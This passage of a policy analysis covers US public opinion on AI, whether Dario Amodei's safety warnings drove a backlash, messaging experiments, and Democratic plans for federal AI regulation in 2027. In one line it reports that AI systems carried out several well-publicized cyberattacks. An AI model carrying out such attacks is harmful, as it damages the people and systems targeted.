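Gavin Baker claimed that Amodei's warnings fueled the backlash, while Amodei answered that distrust was the main cause. Pew's question about daily life offers the best check on these claims because Pew was already asking it before Anthropic was well known.

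The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. It reached 52% by August 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025, in a Pew survey that began less than two weeks after Axios published Amodei's forecast about office jobs. Amodei was speaking much more forcefully by then than in 2023, but the public was no more concerned.

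The increase in 2023 is harder to interpret. That spring, *Time* published Yudkowsky's article, Altman testified in the Senate and the Center for AI Safety released its statement about extinction. In the same months, millions of people were using a chatbot for the first time and reading about students cheating with it. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of chatbots themselves. The figures also stop in mid-2025, before most of the backlash Baker was describing.

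Trust in AI companies was falling even earlier. Edelman, a public relations firm that runs an annual trust survey, reported in 2024 that the share of Americans who trusted them had dropped from 50% to 35% in five years. Anthropic did not exist at the start of that period and was little known for most of it, which supports Amodei's position.

Other causes were more obvious in 2026. People blamed data centers for higher electricity bills, and AI systems carried out several well-publicized cyberattacks. Someone could vote against a data center because of an electricity bill without having heard of Amodei. The evidence therefore fits Amodei's explanation better than Baker's, although the warnings may still have made people who already distrusted AI companies more hostile.

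The warnings did give politicians something to use against the industry. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that technology billionaires "build bunkers while warning" that AI could cause human extinction. He used the companies' own fears as a reason to distrust them. If other politicians do the same, Baker will have been partly right about the harm to the industry.

### Experiments on messages about AI

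Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and published the results in *PNAS* in 2025. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, about its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks.

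The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, so warnings like Amodei's can change what people think. But every group worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction, and reading about extinction did not make people care less about immediate harms, contrary to what some AI ethicists have feared. The study did not test what Baker was talking about, however. The researchers measured worry shortly after people had read a few headlines, and did not ask whether those people would oppose a data center or vote for an AI law. A single headline may also have less effect on someone who has already seen hundreds.

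Hoes and Gilardi compared messages about danger with messages about benefit, but did not test Amodei's combination of the two. A 1999 review by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, which pooled experiments on other subjects, gives some guidance. It found that messages that raise opposing arguments and answer them are, on average, slightly more persuasive than messages that leave them out, while messages that mention them without answering them are slightly less persuasive.

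If this applies to AI, Amodei's essays should be more persuasive when they explain how people can reduce the dangers than when they only mention possible cures alongside possible catastrophes. His November 2026 essay tries to give that explanation, but most voters see only a headline or a clip, which usually includes the danger and leaves out how to reduce it. The experiments O'Keefe pooled also rarely involved a speaker who profited from what he was warning about, and many voters would probably judge Amodei partly on that.

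### The Democrats' plans

Democrats will have a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They agree that AI needs more regulation but not on what kind. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, said in October that he would not rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take power from them. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on December 1, had not said whether he wants a joint committee of both chambers.

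Other Democrats have been more specific:

- Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports.
- Trahan has drafted a bill that would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person.
- Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an independent agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.
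- Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the party's first priority to be a pause on advanced AI development, along with a ban on superintelligence.

House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. That deadline is much shorter than the 15 days SB 53 allows, but the request is not legally binding.

Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. Democrats need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most legislation requires, and he thinks their party's defeat will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump. National Law Review is more doubtful, citing the president's veto and Democrats' disagreements about licensing, liability and taxes. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including those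 of at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump recently wrote that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

Some Republicans do want new rules. In September, Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In November, Nathaniel Moran of Texas became a co-chair of a new House AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier. She credited public interest in the subject and pressure from state laws.

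### First reactions to the five principles

When Amodei published his principles for legislation on November 30, the incoming majority already wanted several of them. On December 4, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed the leading ideas in Congress, including federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reports, which overlap heavily with Amodei's first three principles. The list omitted the two proposals that would slow the technology directly, the waiting period and the industry-wide limits on the pace of progress, and those are the ones he would most need to persuade Congress to accept.

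Some progressives think slowing down is not enough. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by promoting that bill. The same week, Sanders told the Senate that AI should be considered a national emergency and that it was "insane" to keep building something many experts say people cannot control.

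Sanders accepts the warnings but rejects the policy Amodei draws from them. This is a problem for Amodei's two-sided message, since a lawmaker who believes the half about danger may see no reason to let the companies continue. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states has some force, because a ban passed by Congress would not bind China, but people who think the technology will escape everyone's control can reject the objection more easily.

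Conservative commentators objected for nearly the opposite reason. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in National Review, reported that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Hot Air quoted a joke on X that the September essay should have been called "We Must Regulate My Competition". The White House has not endorsed the five principles either, and Trump is unlikely to sign a law containing all of them because he opposes anything that might slow the industry.

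Some safety researchers also raised the charge of regulatory capture. According to Common Dreams (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators do not know how to tell reliably whether a future model will be dangerous. If the government approved models one at a time, they wrote, companies could carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Sacks, by contrast, fears that regulators would block too much. Westover and Sheffield's argument is harder for Amodei to answer, because his proposal depends on tests good enough to justify stopping a model.

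Investors did not seem worried that the principles would hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 9% on the day the principles came out, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. But share prices move for many reasons, and one day's rise cannot show whether investors expected the rules to help the company or did not expect Congress to pass them.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had called Anthropic's October draft "pretty reasonable", was much harsher now. He liked Amodei's essay but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, its own, which did none of the sensible things Amodei was describing. He proposed that somebody write the strong law in the essay and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has promised to make such a law one of his top priorities as chief executive, and the new Congress will give him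 a chance to keep that promise.
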